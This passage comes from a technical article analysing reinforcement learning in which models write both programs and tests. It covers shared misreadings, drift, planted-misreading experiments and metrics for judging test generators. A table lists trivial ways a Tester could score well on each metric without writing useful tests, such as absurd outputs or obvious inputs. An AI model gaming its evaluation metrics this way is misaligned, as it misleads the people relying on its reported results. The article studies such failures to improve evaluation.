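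Higher test accuracy doesn't necessarily help. Suppose only 2% of the tests use inputs on which the correct and misread programs give different outputs, and all of those tests expect the misread output. Test accuracy is 98%, but the misread program passes every test while the correct one passes 98%. GRPO's normalization removes the effect of the gap's size. In a group with four programs of each kind, rewards of 1.00 and 0.98 give advantages of +1 and −1, just as rewards of 1 and 0 would.

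A binary reward has the same threshold. With t = 0.3, b = 0.8 and five tests, the misread program passes all of them 73% of the time and the correct one 25% of the time.

As CURE's theorem predicts when μ is negative (it is −0.18 here), adding tests from the same Tester makes the wrong ranking more certain:

| Number of tests | Correct program passes more | Tie | Misread program passes more |
|---|---|---|---|
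| 1 | 6% | 70% | 24% |
| 10 | 7% | 14% | 79% |
| 50 | under 1% | under 1% | 99% |

With few tests, the correct program can win if the Tester happens to write more correct exposing tests than misread ones. A larger sample makes this unlikely because it doesn't correct the Tester's bias. Majority voting on expected outputs strengthens that bias. With five answers per input, it raises b from 80% to 94% and lowers the correct program's pass rate from 76% to 72%.

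CodeT ranks each group of programs by multiplying the number of programs in it by the number of tests they pass, so it can still select the correct program if enough copies of it exist. At these pass rates, correct programs would have to outnumber those based on the misreading by about 5 to 4, which is unlikely if the Coder misreads the task as often as the Tester does.

### A simplified model of drift

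When one policy writes both the programs and the tests, training can push both towards the same reading. Let q be the share of programs that follow the misreading, and assume that the same share of exposing tests follows it. Under a pure agreement reward, a misread program scores t(2q − 1) higher than a correct one. A misread exposing test passes with a share q of the programs and a correct one with a share 1 − q, so the misread test scores 2q − 1 higher. Both differences are positive when q is above one half.

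Suppose each round of training shifts the log-odds of the misreading in proportion to this lead:

$$\log\frac{q_{k+1}}{1-q_{k+1}} = \log\frac{q_k}{1-q_k} + \eta\,(2q_k-1)$$

The constant η sets how fast the misreading's share changes. With η = 1, a starting share of 60% grows to 65%, 71%, 79%, 87%, 93% and 97% over six rounds, while a starting share of 40% shrinks to 3%. A share of exactly 50% stays constant, but any small deviation from it grows.

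This is a simplified model, not a measurement from a training run. It has only two readings, no sampling noise and no outside check, and it assumes that the misreading starts with the same share in both roles. With a separate Coder and Tester, most programs could start with one reading and most tests with the other. If 30% of the programs and 70% of the exposing tests followed the misreading, the tests would push the programs towards the misreading while the programs pushed the tests away from it, and the result would depend on which changed faster.

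The model also explains why agreement training can work. If the policy usually reads a task correctly, the same mechanism suppresses its occasional misreadings. *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?* cites a similar finding by He and colleagues (2026), that rewards based on a model's own judgments reinforce the answers it already tends to give. This helps only when the answers the model is more confident in are also more likely to be correct.

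### Do models make the same mistakes twice?

The argument so far assumes that the Coder's errors and the Tester's errors are correlated. In *Coding Triangle*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) looked for this correlation on 200 problems from the programming contest site AtCoder. They ran each model's programs on the official tests and on two sets of tests from the same model. In one set, the model wrote both the inputs and the expected outputs. In the other, the model supplied random inputs and a correct solution produced the expected outputs.

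Pass rates on the fully self-written tests exceeded those on the official tests by up to 40%. When a correct solution supplied the expected outputs, the excess was at most 5%. The inputs in the two sets also differed, and the two maximums may come from different problems, so the difference between them doesn't isolate the effect of the expected outputs. Still, it suggests that easy inputs explain only a small part of the excess. On some of the hardest problems, none of one model's programs passed the official tests, but some passed all of the model's own tests. Self-written tests did catch some faulty programs, so the errors in the code and the tests overlap only partly.

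Zhang and colleagues also compared which official tests the faulty programs failed. Most pairs of model-written programs scored above 0.8 on a similarity scale with a maximum of 1, while human submissions varied much more. The high scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because two programs that each fail 5% of the tests score 0.8 even if they fail entirely different ones. Programs from several models together showed more distinct patterns of failure than programs from any one model, which is stronger evidence.

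The overlap is larger when the model has seen the code. Konstantinou measured this with five models on HumanEval+, MBPP and BigCodeBench. For each task, the study kept the faulty model-written program that failed the fewest reference tests, excluding any that failed more than half. The model that wrote the program then wrote tests, either later in the same conversation or in a new one with only the task description. A fault counted as detected if a test failed on the faulty program and passed on the reference program. Tests written from the description alone detected 25% of the faults, compared with 14% for tests written after the code.

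Seeing the code seems to have changed the tests' expected outputs more than their inputs. In the notation above, this would mean it raised b without lowering t. Konstantinou did not measure the correctness of the expected outputs directly, but neither the number of tests nor line coverage explains the difference in faults detected. With the code in view and instructions to check and revise its tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests, compared with 4,374 from the description alone, but detected fewer faults. Tests written from the description were often less likely to reach the faulty behaviour than tests written with the code in view, yet they detected more faults.

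When a model saw the code, adding the description improved detection by only 1.9 percentage points on average. On MBPP, even deliberately vague descriptions alone beat the original description plus the code by 10.6 to 14.0 points.

Hiding the code therefore helps, but the better workflow still missed three quarters of the faults. The faults were deliberately hard to catch, and the study doesn't show how many were missed because the tests repeated the misreading and how many because no test used an input that would expose them. Both workflows used the same model, so the comparison measures the effect of seeing the code, not of sharing weights.

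Separate authors can make the same mistakes. In an experiment John Knight and Nancy Leveson published in 1986, independently developed versions of a program failed together more often than if their failures had been statistically independent. In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) apply this lesson to coding agents. They argue that a second agent reduces shared errors only if it doesn't inherit the first agent's interpretation from that agent's code, explanations or tests.

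Sion and April, however, found no shared misreadings in their own experiment. Claude Sonnet 5.5 built three small services from precise specifications, five times each. All 15 programs passed the hidden tests. The model's tests were incomplete, but its code was correct in the places they missed. Sion and April then measured how many of 46 planted faults the tests could catch. The builder's tests caught 85.1%. A second instance of the same model, which first wrote tests from the specification alone and then added more after reading the code, caught 95.4%. GPT-5.5 in the second role caught 85.1%, so switching to another company's model didn't help.

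So b can be close to zero when a strong model works from a precise description. The experiment can't show whether two companies' models would share a misreading, because none occurred, and the gap between the two verifiers may reflect their skill at testing. The specification-only stage produced at least one open question in 91.1% of its runs, and such questions can reveal an ambiguous phrase before either role settles on a reading.

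### CoSPlay's repair step

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CoSPlay*, try to break up matching errors without any trusted tests or programs. CoSPlay changes no weights. It has a model write a pool of programs and a pool of tests for one problem, then improves both pools over several rounds. Hu and colleagues call a match between a wrong program and a wrong test "spurious coupling". Each round has four steps:

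1. Replace programs that fail every test.
2. Find the test with the lowest pass rate above zero. Show the model this test and the programs that pass it, and ask for a new test that avoids the same agreement.
3. Find the test with the highest pass rate below 100%, and ask the model to fix the programs that fail it.
4. Replace tests that every program passes or no program passes.

Step 2 is the repair step. A test that only a few programs pass may match one mistake, and using it to correct other programs would spread that mistake. Hu and colleagues assume only that the chosen test is the most suspicious one, not that it is wrong.

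Suppose 13 of 16 programs behave like A and three like B. Then 13 programs pass T2, which correctly expects 3 for n = 5, and three pass T3. Step 2 replaces T3, and step 3 uses T2 to fix the three incorrect programs. If 13 programs behave like B instead, step 2 replaces T2, and step 3 asks the model to change the three correct programs so that they pass T3. If all 16 behave like B, no program passes T2, and step 4 replaces it. Hu and colleagues note that a test no program passes may expose a bug that all the programs share. They give this as a reason to keep such tests during step 1, but step 4 still replaces them.

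Removing step 2 lowered the accuracy of CoSPlay's final choices, so replacing suspicious tests helped on average. One would expect this if most misreadings on those problems were in the minority.

The theoretical analysis shows how much harder a shared misreading is to overcome than scattered mistakes. It solves CURE's condition, that μ be positive, for test accuracy. Correct programs pass more tests on average only if test accuracy exceeds

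$$\rho^* = \frac{p_{00}}{1-p_{01}+p_{00}}$$

If wrong programs pass 30% of correct tests (p_01) and 5% of false ones (p_00), a test accuracy of 7% is enough. Hu and colleagues expect p_00 to be small because wrong programs usually fail in different ways. But a program based on a misreading of the task passes every test based on the same misreading, so p_00 is 1. In the example with t = 0.3 and b = 0.8, it also passes 92% of the correct tests. The required test accuracy rises to 93%, but the actual accuracy is 76%.

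In the experiments, tests that more programs passed were also more likely to be correct, but this doesn't rule out the problem. Suppose 80% of the programs in the example follow the misreading. On average, 94% of the programs pass a correct test, because most correct tests aren't exposing and every program passes those. Only 80% pass a false test. Pass counts therefore look like a good guide overall, but among the exposing tests, 80% of the programs pass the false ones and only 20% pass the correct ones.

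CoSPlay's last stage can't correct such a majority either. It runs the top-scoring programs on random inputs and chooses from the largest group with matching outputs. The supporting proof treats a wrong group's outputs as a fixed list, which a wrong program becomes less likely to match as random inputs are added. In practice, all programs run on the same inputs, so copies of B always match one another and form the largest group if they outnumber the correct programs.

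### An experiment with planted misreadings

On ordinary tasks, researchers rarely know in advance which misreadings a model has. *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, a November 2026 preprint from the company AltSlate Labs, avoids this problem by planting specific misreadings. The AltSlate team fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base to read "at most n" as "below n" and to count "the k-th smallest" from zero, so that it took the second-smallest value to be the "first smallest". They made one version with strong planting and one with weak planting. On items that exposed the "at most" misreading, the strong version gave the misread answer 92% of the time and the weak version 75%, up from 12% before planting. For "k-th smallest", the rates were 100% and 99%, up from 5%.

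Training then repeated the following steps:

1. The model writes a one-sentence task, a program for it and one call to that program.
2. The trainer produces an answer key for the call.
3. The model sees only the sentence and the call, and predicts the output eight times.
4. The trainer keeps the task if between one and seven predictions match the key, and fine-tunes the model on up to two of the matching responses.

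The experiment compared two answer keys and a control. The first key was the output of the program the model had just written. For the second, the original model, which didn't have the planted misreadings, wrote its own program for the same sentence, and the trainer used that program's output on the same input. The control used the first key but left out tasks about the two misread phrases.

The table shows how often the model answered correctly, after three rounds, on items that expose the misreading of "at most". Each version was trained twice.

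| Run | After planting | Key from the model's own code | Control | Key from the unplanted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong planting, first run | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.58 |
| Strong planting, second run | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| Weak planting, first run | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.23 |
| Weak planting, second run | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.29 |

The model's own code gave the misread count on all 1,302 "at most" tasks that the team checked. This was almost guaranteed, because the planting included programs with the mistake. The first strongly planted run reached 0.88 after six rounds with the unplanted model's key.

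The own-code runs give mixed support to the drift model. The share of misread answers rose from 0.75 to 0.83 and 0.88 in the weakly planted runs but fell from about 0.92 to 0.81 in the strongly planted ones. Both changes came mostly from answers that fitted neither reading, and the team doesn't interpret them as a shift between the two readings. A large majority of answers already followed the misreading at the start, so the experiment provides little evidence about how a misreading grows from a 60% share.

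The second half of the study used mistakes the original model already made about Python, such as rounding 54.5 to 55 when Python rounds it to 54. As in Absolute Zero, the task was to predict a program's output, so the answer key came from running the program and was always correct. The rate of this rounding error fell from about 0.61 to 0.04 in both runs.

### Three conditions for a correction

AltSlate describes three conditions for training to correct a misreading directly. The model has to write a task that exposes the misreading, the answer key has to contradict it, and the model has to give the key's answer in at least one of its eight attempts, because otherwise there is no correct response to train on. GRPO has the same limitation when every attempt in a group fails.

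The third condition was the obstacle to correcting the "k-th smallest" misreading. In the first round with strong planting, the unplanted model's key was correct on 395 of the 428 tasks the team could check, but the planted model almost never gave the correct answer. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of being correct, only about 8% of tasks would have at least one correct attempt in eight. In the run itself, one such task entered the training data in the first round and 28 did in the sixth. After six rounds, the rate of misread answers had fallen only from 1.00 to 0.96. In one later run it fell to 0.61, and only eight such tasks had entered training before it began to fall. The team doesn't know why that run differed.

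Meeting the conditions doesn't make the timing predictable. Of the "at most" runs, the one that began with the fewest usable tasks (nine) improved fastest. Error rates can also change without direct training. In the Python half, the rate of the rounding mistake fell from 0.61 to 0.37 in one control run that never trained on it.

### A new error on neighbouring inputs

Correcting the "at most" misreading introduced another mistake. When n is not in the list, "at most n" and "below n" give the same count, so the model could answer these cases correctly despite its misreading. After training with the unplanted model's key, it began to count the next value above n as well. In one response, it listed 17 among the prices "at most 16".

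In the first strongly planted run, the share of answers above the true count on neighbouring cases rose from 0.07 to 0.38 after three rounds and 0.46 after six. The other three runs reached 0.18 to 0.24 after three rounds. A benchmark with only exposing items would have shown nearly complete success.

The training data contained too little evidence to rule out the new rule, because the limit was absent from the list in only 4 of 10,924 "at most" tasks. Nearly every correction therefore amounted to "count one more value". Some training responses also reached the correct total by faulty reasoning. Of the 840 responses that the team could analyse, 95 listed a value above the limit. The planting data may have contributed too, because the limit always appeared in the list there. The study can't separate these explanations.

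A test suite therefore needs more than correct exposing tests. Suppose a program counts everything up to and including the first value at or above n. It passes T2, because 5 is in the list, but fails T1, where n = 6 and the program wrongly includes 9. T1 can therefore catch the error that may replace B's, even though it can't distinguish A from B.

### Asking for the missing inputs

The team then tried to fill the gap by asking for tasks in which the limit was absent from the list. The planted model produced 2,061 tasks with a call the team could check, and none of those calls used a list without the limit. Instead, the model often moved the request into the task description. Some descriptions said that n does not appear in the list, but the list in the call contained it. Others redefined the task, with clauses such as "the cap value itself does not count".

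Such a clause makes the misreading the correct interpretation. The unplanted model followed the clause when it wrote its program, so its key agreed with the planted model's. The trainer used this agreement to identify tasks with no limit, so it misclassified the tasks with the clause as the missing cases. In one run, 54 to 88 tasks per round rewarded the "below n" count. Training never included a real neighbouring case, so the experiment doesn't show whether such cases would prevent the new error.

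These inputs were completely absent as a side effect of the planting. Given the same requests, the original model produced 170 checkable tasks, of which 46 (27%) had an absent limit. But it also added rules and redefinitions to many of the others, and an independent answer key doesn't help if the model that writes the task changes the question.

These results come from one 4B model, with two runs for each main condition and as few as 76 training examples in a round. The model predicted outputs instead of writing programs, and it was trained with filtered fine-tuning instead of GRPO. The preprint's code and data are available only on request. The unplanted model was an unusually good source of answers because the team knew it lacked the planted misreadings, though it still made the "k-th smallest" mistake on 5% to 34% of the relevant tasks, depending on the run. Someone who picks a second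 model without such knowledge would probably benefit less.

### Whether trusted tests or a reference program prevent the drift

CURE, UTRL and Code-A1 use trusted data as well as agreement between code and tests. Ground-truth tests can catch a shared misreading, but only if they include a case that exposes it. Zhang and colleagues observe that the official tests for some AtCoder problems miss edge cases and may accept wrong programs. If each ground-truth test independently has a 5% chance of exposing the misreading, a set of five will miss it 77% of the time, and a set of 50 will miss it 8% of the time.

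Without an exposing case, CURE can even train the Tester towards the misreading. In the earlier example where the ground-truth tests use only n = 1 and n = 6, the trainer labels B correct. If the Coder writes 12 programs like B and four like C, T3 earns a reward of 4, because all the B programs pass it and all the C programs fail it. T2, the correct exposing test, earns 0. Adding a ground-truth test with n = 5 stops the trainer from labelling B correct, but until the Coder samples a correct program to learn from, B still earns more reward than C because it passes more ground-truth tests.

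How much a reference program helps depends on whether the trainer removes false tests, as in UTRL, or corrects their expected outputs, as in Code-A1. With t = 0.3 and b = 0.8, and assuming a correct reference program, the pass rates are as follows:

| Treatment of false tests | Correct program | Misread program |
|---|---|---|
| Keep them (agreement only) | 76% | 94% |
| Remove them, as in UTRL | 100% | 92% |
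| Correct their outputs, as in Code-A1 | 100% | 70% |

Both treatments give the correct program a higher reward, except when the Tester misreads every exposing input (b = 1) under UTRL. UTRL removes the tests that the Tester misread, so no exposing tests remain and both programs earn full reward. Under Code-A1's correction, the program based on the misreading still fails 30% of the tests.

Correction in turn depends on t. If the Tester never writes an input where n appears in the list, the reference program has nothing to correct, and A and B score the same. The reward then no longer reinforces the Coder's misreading, but it doesn't discourage it.

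## Measuring a test generator while it trains

A Tester can earn a steady training reward without ever writing a test that exposes a bug, and that reward scores its tests against the Coder's latest programs, which change at every step. The trainer therefore needs a separate measure of whether the tests are improving.

### An unchanged Tester with a falling attack rate

Suppose half of a Tester's tests are T1, which has n = 6 and catches only program C, and the other half are T2, which has n = 5 and catches both B and C. Early in training, four of the Coder's 16 programs are like A, four are like B and eight are like C. Later, twelve are like A, three are like B and one is like C. The last column of the table shows a Tester that has learned to write T2 three times out of four.

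| Average share of programs that fail a test | Early programs, original Tester | Later programs, same Tester | Later programs, better Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the Coder's programs | 62.5% | 15.6% | 20.3% |
| The Coder's faulty programs | 83.3% | 62.5% | 81.3% |
| One copy each of B and C | 75% | 75% | 87.5% |

Over all programs, the rate falls from 62.5% to 15.6% although the Tester writes the same tests. Part of the fall comes from the additional correct programs, which no valid test can catch. Without the correct programs, the rate still falls from 83.3% to 62.5%, because the remaining faulty programs have subtler bugs. Even the better Tester scores lower against the later programs than the original did against the early ones. Only the bottom row, which uses the same two faulty programs each time, shows that the Tester stayed the same and then improved.

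CURE's reward counts the wrong programs that fail a correct test, so this unchanged Tester's average reward would drop from 10 to 2.5. In Code-A1, an unchanged Tester's reward can rise, because the reward increases with the Coder's pass rate on stored tests. If a suite is fully valid and the program passes 60% of it, the Tester earns 0.65 when the program passes 20% of the stored tests and 0.80 when it passes 80%.

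Wang and colleagues note in the Code-A1 paper that the Tester's reward stays highest at α = 0.5, and they take this as a sign that the tests are valid and effective. But α sets the weights within the reward, so curves for different values of α measure different quantities.

### What each metric measures

Evaluators can use several metrics to assess a Tester outside the training loop, but a Tester can score well on any one of them without writing useful tests. In the table, a false positive is a correct program that fails the tests, and a false negative is a faulty program that passes them. Lower is better for both error rates.

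| Metric | Definition | Trivial way to score well |
|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | Share of tests whose expected output is correct | Use inputs with obvious outputs, such as an empty list |
| Attack rate | Share of tests that make a faulty program fail | Write absurd expected outputs |
| Mutation score | Share of deliberately altered programs that a test suite catches | Add more tests, or false ones if nobody checks them |
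| Coverage | Share of a program's lines or branches that the tests run | Use many varied inputs with any expected output |
| False-positive rate | Share of correct programs that fail | Write tests that every program passes |
| False-negative rate | Share of faulty programs that pass | Write tests that every program fails |

Published attack rates aren't always comparable. Prasad and colleagues judge only the test's input, while Li and colleagues also require a correct expected output. This extra requirement cut the attack rate of one of their ATGen Testers by about half.

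Changing "<=" to "<" turns program A into program B, which is a typical alteration in mutation testing. Mutation score therefore distinguishes T1 from T2, although both have full branch coverage. *RM -RF* (Bruches, Grebenkin and colleagues, 2026) cites a study at Meta in which engineers accepted over 70% of the generated tests. Many of the accepted tests added no line coverage but substantially raised the mutation score. *RM -RF* itself counts a correct test as useful if adding it to the existing suite raises coverage or mutation score, so a copy of an existing test does not count.

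Some of the altered programs used to compute a mutation score behave exactly like the original, so no valid test can catch them. The evaluator has to remove them or accept a maximum score below 100%. Small edits also imitate small coding mistakes better than the omission of a whole requirement.

The false-positive and false-negative rates depend on how many tests a program must pass. If 82.3% of tests are correct and their errors are independent, a binary reward rejects a correct program (a false positive) 62% of the time with five tests and 96% of the time with 16. Adding tests also lowers the false-negative rate, so an evaluator needs both rates. CURE's p_01 and p_00 are the false-negative rates for a single correct test and a single incorrect test, respectively.

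### A fixed panel of programs

A Tester can't lower both error rates with a trivial strategy, but the rates can be compared over time only if the programs stay the same. The trainer should therefore keep a fixed set of tasks out of training, each with several correct and several faulty programs. At every checkpoint (saved version of the model), the Tester writes new tests for these tasks, and the trainer runs them on the same programs. Liang and colleagues similarly argue for held-out evaluation whose results don't feed back into generation. They also want evaluators to check that tests both catch invalid behaviour and accept permitted behaviour.

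The correct programs should differ wherever the task allows, for example in how they order tied items, so that overly strict tests produce false positives. The faulty programs should range from crude to subtle and include plausible misreadings such as B. The prompts, sampling settings and number of tests have to stay constant. A white-box Tester needs to write separate tests for each program.

If the trainer uses panel scores to choose the best checkpoint, those scores will be slightly too favourable, so the final figures should come from a second panel. Prasad and colleagues, for instance, chose checkpoints and prompts on a separate validation set.

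Running a panel takes little compute compared with training. With 200 tasks, and ten programs and 16 black-box tests per task, each check takes 32,000 program runs. One training step of Code-A1, with its 256 tasks, takes about 82,000 runs on new tests alone.

ATGen's evaluation used something close to such a panel, with 911 fixed pairs of a task and a faulty program. Before training, 26.6% of the 7B model's tests were correct, and 14.4% were correct and exposed the fault. After adversarial training in the adaptive mode, these figures rose to 74.4% and 37.0%. The share of correct tests that exposed the fault was 54% before training and 50% after. The Tester therefore produced many more useful tests mainly because it got more outputs right. The comparison is rough because the correct tests before and after training may belong to different tasks.

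### CURE's rise in test accuracy

CURE reports much larger gains in test accuracy than in coding. The table shows its 14B model before and after training.

| Benchmark | Test accuracy before | Test accuracy after | Problems solved before | Problems solved after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 27.8% | 73.3% | 36.4% | 47.5% |
| MBPP | 72.8% | 91.6% | 76.3% | 78.5% |
| LiveCodeBench | 35.7% | 81.4% | 33.5% | 40.5% |
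| CodeContests | 43.8% | 86.0% | 25.6% | 32.1% |
| CodeForces | 20.7% | 82.3% | 7.3% | 12.1% |

On CodeForces, test accuracy rose by 61.6 points with a standard error of 3.8, which is too large a rise to attribute to chance. Better formatting doesn't explain it either, because only about 1% of the untrained model's tests had an unusable format. The model may have become better at working out outputs or learned to choose inputs whose outputs are easier to work out. CURE's prompt already includes an instruction to choose an input that the model can handle reliably, and training may have made the model better at following it.

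In principle, a shift toward easier inputs could account for the whole rise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gets 90% of outputs right on easy inputs and 5% on hard ones, both before and after training. Its test accuracy is then about 20% if 18% of its inputs are easy, and 82% if 91% are easy.

The trained model's results fit this explanation. Its test accuracy is between 81% and 86% on LiveCodeBench, CodeContests and CodeForces, even though it solves 40.5% of the problems on LiveCodeBench and only 12.1% on CodeForces. One would expect this pattern from a Tester that can find a manageable input for almost any problem.

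Manageable inputs aren't necessarily weak tests. Three of the trained model's tests in the CURE paper's appendix are all correct but differ in what they catch:

- One task is to split a list into three consecutive parts so that the sum of their first elements is as small as possible. The model chose [2, 3, 4, 1], which has only three possible splits, and checked them all to get 6. A program that simply adds the first three numbers returns 9 and fails. It would pass the task's own example, [1, 2, 3, 12], where the answer is also 6.
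- Another task is to go through a row of devices and count those with charge left, where each counted device takes one unit of charge from every later one. The model's test has the charges [1, 0, 2, 0, 3] and expects 3. A program that ignores the loss of charge and counts the nonzero values also returns 3. The task's example, [1, 1, 2, 1, 3], would catch this program, because it returns 5 instead of 3.
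- The last task is to count the elements whose values occur most often. The model's test has one 1, two 2s, three 3s and four 4s, and expects 4. A program that returns the highest frequency and ignores ties passes. The task's example has two values tied at two occurrences each, so it would catch the mistake.

Two of the three tests therefore miss a mistake that the example in the task description would catch, and a test accuracy of 100% on these tasks would not reveal this.

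However, the tests can't have been trivial in general. After training, Best-of-N solved 25.9% of the CodeForces problems. If every program had passed every test, it would have solved about 12.1%, the same as a single attempt. Selection therefore added 13.8 points, compared with 5.2 before training, when it raised the rate from 7.3% to 12.5%.

The 14B model's programs also changed during training, which complicates that comparison. Another CURE experiment avoids this problem by using GPT-4o-mini as a fixed Coder. On CodeForces, GPT-4o-mini solved 12.0% of the problems in a single attempt, 13.5% when it used its own tests to choose among 16 programs, and 21.2% when CURE's trained 4B model wrote the tests. The trained 4B model was also a better Tester than its untrained version.

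Easier inputs could explain much of the rise in accuracy and even some of the improvement in selection. About 88% of the trained 14B model's attempts on CodeForces are wrong, so simple tests can catch many crude mistakes. A simple test with a correct output is also more useful than a hard one with a wrong output. To test this explanation, one could have the untrained and trained models predict outputs for the same inputs, including those each model generated. If the trained model did no better, the gain would have come from its choice of inputs. The CURE paper doesn't report this comparison.

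The accuracy figure also depends on the programs that check the tests. For CodeForces, Wang and colleagues used programs from the reasoning model QwQ-32B that passed all the ground-truth tests within three attempts. Problems that QwQ-32B failed to solve would have no such program, so the 82.3% may cover an easier set of problems than the 12.1% does.

The same 14B model was much less accurate on other tasks. Code-A1 tested it on UnLeakedTestBench, a benchmark built from real-world functions, and found that 32.2% of the tests it generated were correct. Part of the gap may come from the format, because CURE trained the model to write plain text inputs and outputs instead of the assertions Code-A1 used.

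### Code-A1's combined score

Code-A1's main test-writing results come from a tenth of UnLeakedTestBench. A test is valid if the original function passes it, and the mutation score measures how many altered versions of the function the valid tests catch. The combined score multiplies accuracy by mutation score, both measured with five tests. The table compares Testers trained only with supervised fine-tuning to Testers that went through Code-A1's full training.

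| Size and training | Test accuracy | Mutation score, one test | Mutation score, five tests | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, fine-tuning only | 14.76 | 14.53 | 29.45 | 4.35 |
| 1.5B, Code-A1 | 27.05 | 17.31 | 26.41 | 7.14 |
| 3B, fine-tuning only | 23.51 | 26.77 | 36.29 | 8.53 |
| 3B, Code-A1 | 30.86 | 26.44 | 49.56 | 15.29 |
| 7B, fine-tuning only | 28.72 | 31.33 | 50.85 | 14.60 |
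| 7B, Code-A1 | 37.15 | 35.50 | 53.14 | 19.74 |

At 1.5B, the combined score rose by 64% because test accuracy rose by 83%, but the five-test mutation score fell by 10%. With a single test, Code-A1's Tester caught more altered functions than the fine-tuned Tester. Going from one test to five doubled the fine-tuned Tester's mutation score but raised Code-A1's by only about 50%, probably because Code-A1's tests were individually stronger but more alike. The five-test mutation score rose at 3B and 7B, so the fall at 1.5B isn't a general effect of the method.

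Wang and colleagues' trained 3B Tester scored higher than the untrained 7B model, 15.29 to 14.72, because more of its tests were correct. The 7B model had the higher mutation score, 51.25 to 49.56. Wang and colleagues nonetheless conclude that adversarial training finds "bug-revealing patterns" more effectively than a larger model does.

Mutation scores are hard to compare between Testers with different accuracy when only valid tests count. If the score leaves out functions with no valid test, it covers different functions for each Tester. The fine-tuned 1.5B model may have written valid tests mainly for simple functions whose altered versions are easy to catch, so its higher score doesn't show that it tests better. If functions with no valid test count as zero instead, the mutation score already penalises false tests, and multiplying by accuracy penalises them again.

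A mutation score is the share of altered programs that the tests catch, so the combined score can't measure the proportion of tests that are both valid and able to expose faults, although Wang and colleagues say it reflects that proportion. Suppose five of ten tests are valid, and one of them catches every altered program while the other four catch none. The combined score is 50%, but only 10% of the tests are both valid and able to expose faults.

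Counting directly, as Prasad and colleagues did, avoids this problem. For their untrained 32B model with the faulty program in its prompt, counting gave 29%, while multiplying the attack rate by test accuracy would give 25%. Accuracy and fault detection should still be reported separately so readers can see which changed.

### Training a new Coder on frozen tests

Another way to judge a Tester is to freeze it, train a new Coder on its tests and measure the Coder on an independent benchmark. This method doesn't require a formula for combining accuracy with fault detection. Wang and colleagues used it for Code-A1 with a 1.5B Coder and averaged the scores over the paper's usual three coding benchmarks.

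| Source of the tests | New Coder's average score |
|---|---|
| No training | 51.21 |
| Untrained Tester | 55.40 |
| Tester with fine-tuning only | 56.22 |
| Tests supplied with the data | 56.23 |
| Code-A1's Tester | 56.75 |

Code-A1's tests gave the best result, 0.52 points ahead of the supplied tests. The Coder gained 5.5 points with Code-A1's tests and 4.2 with tests from the untrained model, so the quality of the tests made a fairly small difference. Full co-evolution, in which the Tester keeps changing, reached 56.95, only 0.2 points more than training on a fixed set of tests from the finished Tester.

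Wang and colleagues describe the supplied tests as human-annotated and conclude that Code-A1's tests can replace manual annotation. But the tasks come from KodCode, a dataset described as synthetic in its title, so models may have written some of the supplied tests. Wang and colleagues also don't say in their account of the experiment whether they used a reference program to remove or correct false tests before training. If they did, the experiment measures the quality of the Tester's inputs more than its ability to write complete tests.

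In CURE's version of the experiment, the trained 4B model wrote the tests used to train Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. After 150 steps, the 14B model's gains in coding, test accuracy and Best-of-N were close to those from training on labelled tests. This suggests that a good Tester can replace labelled tests on new tasks, although this Tester had learned from ground-truth tests.

The 4B model is much better at programming than the 14B model because it reasons at length before answering. It solves 30.9% of the CodeForces problems, while the untrained 14B model solves 7.3%. The experiment did not include a run with tests from the untrained 4B model, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from CURE's training.

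ATGen's experiment includes an untrained Tester. A 3B Coder trained on tests from ATGen's 7B model did better on two benchmarks than one trained on tests from the untrained 7B model or from UTGen.

### Errors that the new Coder shares

A frozen-tester experiment can fail to detect a misreading that the Tester and the new Coder share. If the Coder already treats "at most n" as "below n", tests such as T3 reward code it would have written anyway. The Coder's score doesn't fall, because it was already failing those problems.

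Suppose a benchmark has 100 problems and both models misread the same five. Training with labelled tests would teach the Coder to solve three of the five, while training with generated tests would leave it failing all of them. If the generated tests cover edge cases better and help the Coder solve four more of the other problems, its final score is one point higher than with labelled tests. You can't tell from the average that the misreading survived. The benchmark may not even count the five programs as wrong if none of its own tests exposes the error.

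The models in these experiments are related, so they are likely to share misreadings. Code-A1's new Coder started from the same 1.5B model as the Tester. In CURE's experiment, the 4B and 14B models differ in size and generation, but both belong to the Qwen family. So does QwQ-32B, whose programs checked the tests on CodeForces. If a QwQ-32B program contains a misreading that the ground-truth tests don't expose, a test with the same misreading counts as correct.

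A fixed panel can reveal such errors if it includes a correct program and one that misreads the same task, both labelled by someone who has checked the intended meaning. On a panel with A and B, a Tester that writes T3 produces a false positive for A and a false negative for B. The panel should also include programs that fail on neighbouring inputs, such as an n that isn't in the list. The panel can detect only the misreadings that someone thought to include.

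## What the published systems report

Most co-evolution papers from 2025 and 2026 report gains of a few points in code generation. They use different starting models, benchmarks and trusted data, so comparing their figures requires care.

### Systems and their supervision

The table below includes three precursors. One of them, MPSC (2023), generates programs, tests and specifications for a task and selects the program most consistent with the rest. In the last column, "neither" means a method uses neither ground-truth tests nor reference programs to calculate rewards or choose programs.

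| System | Models that learn | Objective | Source of expected outputs | Trusted information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPSC (2023, precursor) | None | Consistency between programs, tests and specifications | Model's prediction | Neither |
| CodeDPO (2024, precursor) | Coder | Mutual ranking of programs and tests | Model's prediction | Neither |
| AutoIF (2024, precursor) | Model that follows instructions | Agreement between checkers and test cases | Model's prediction | Neither |
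| Sol-Ver (2025) | One Llama 3.1 8B in both roles | Agreement | Majority vote | Neither |
| Absolute Zero (2025) | One Qwen2.5 model in both roles, 7B or 14B | Correct predictions on tasks of suitable difficulty | Running the model's own programs | Neither |
| CURE (2025) | One model in both roles: Qwen2.5 7B or 14B, or Qwen3 4B | Tests that separate correct from wrong programs | Model's prediction | Ground-truth tests |
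| UTRL (2025) | Two Qwen3 4B models | Opposing | Prediction, filtered by a reference program | Reference program |
| ATGen (2025) | Tester, up to 7B | Tests that expose a faulty program | Prediction, checked against a reference program | Both |
| Self-play SWE-RL (December 2025) | One 32B model in both roles | Planting and repairing bugs | Tests in the repository | Working repositories |
| ACE (2026) | One model with two adapters, up to 7B | Inputs that make some programs crash | None | Ground-truth tests |
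| RLAnything (2026) | 7B Coder and 14B Tester | As CURE, with adjusted task difficulty | Model's prediction | Ground-truth tests, some written by a model |
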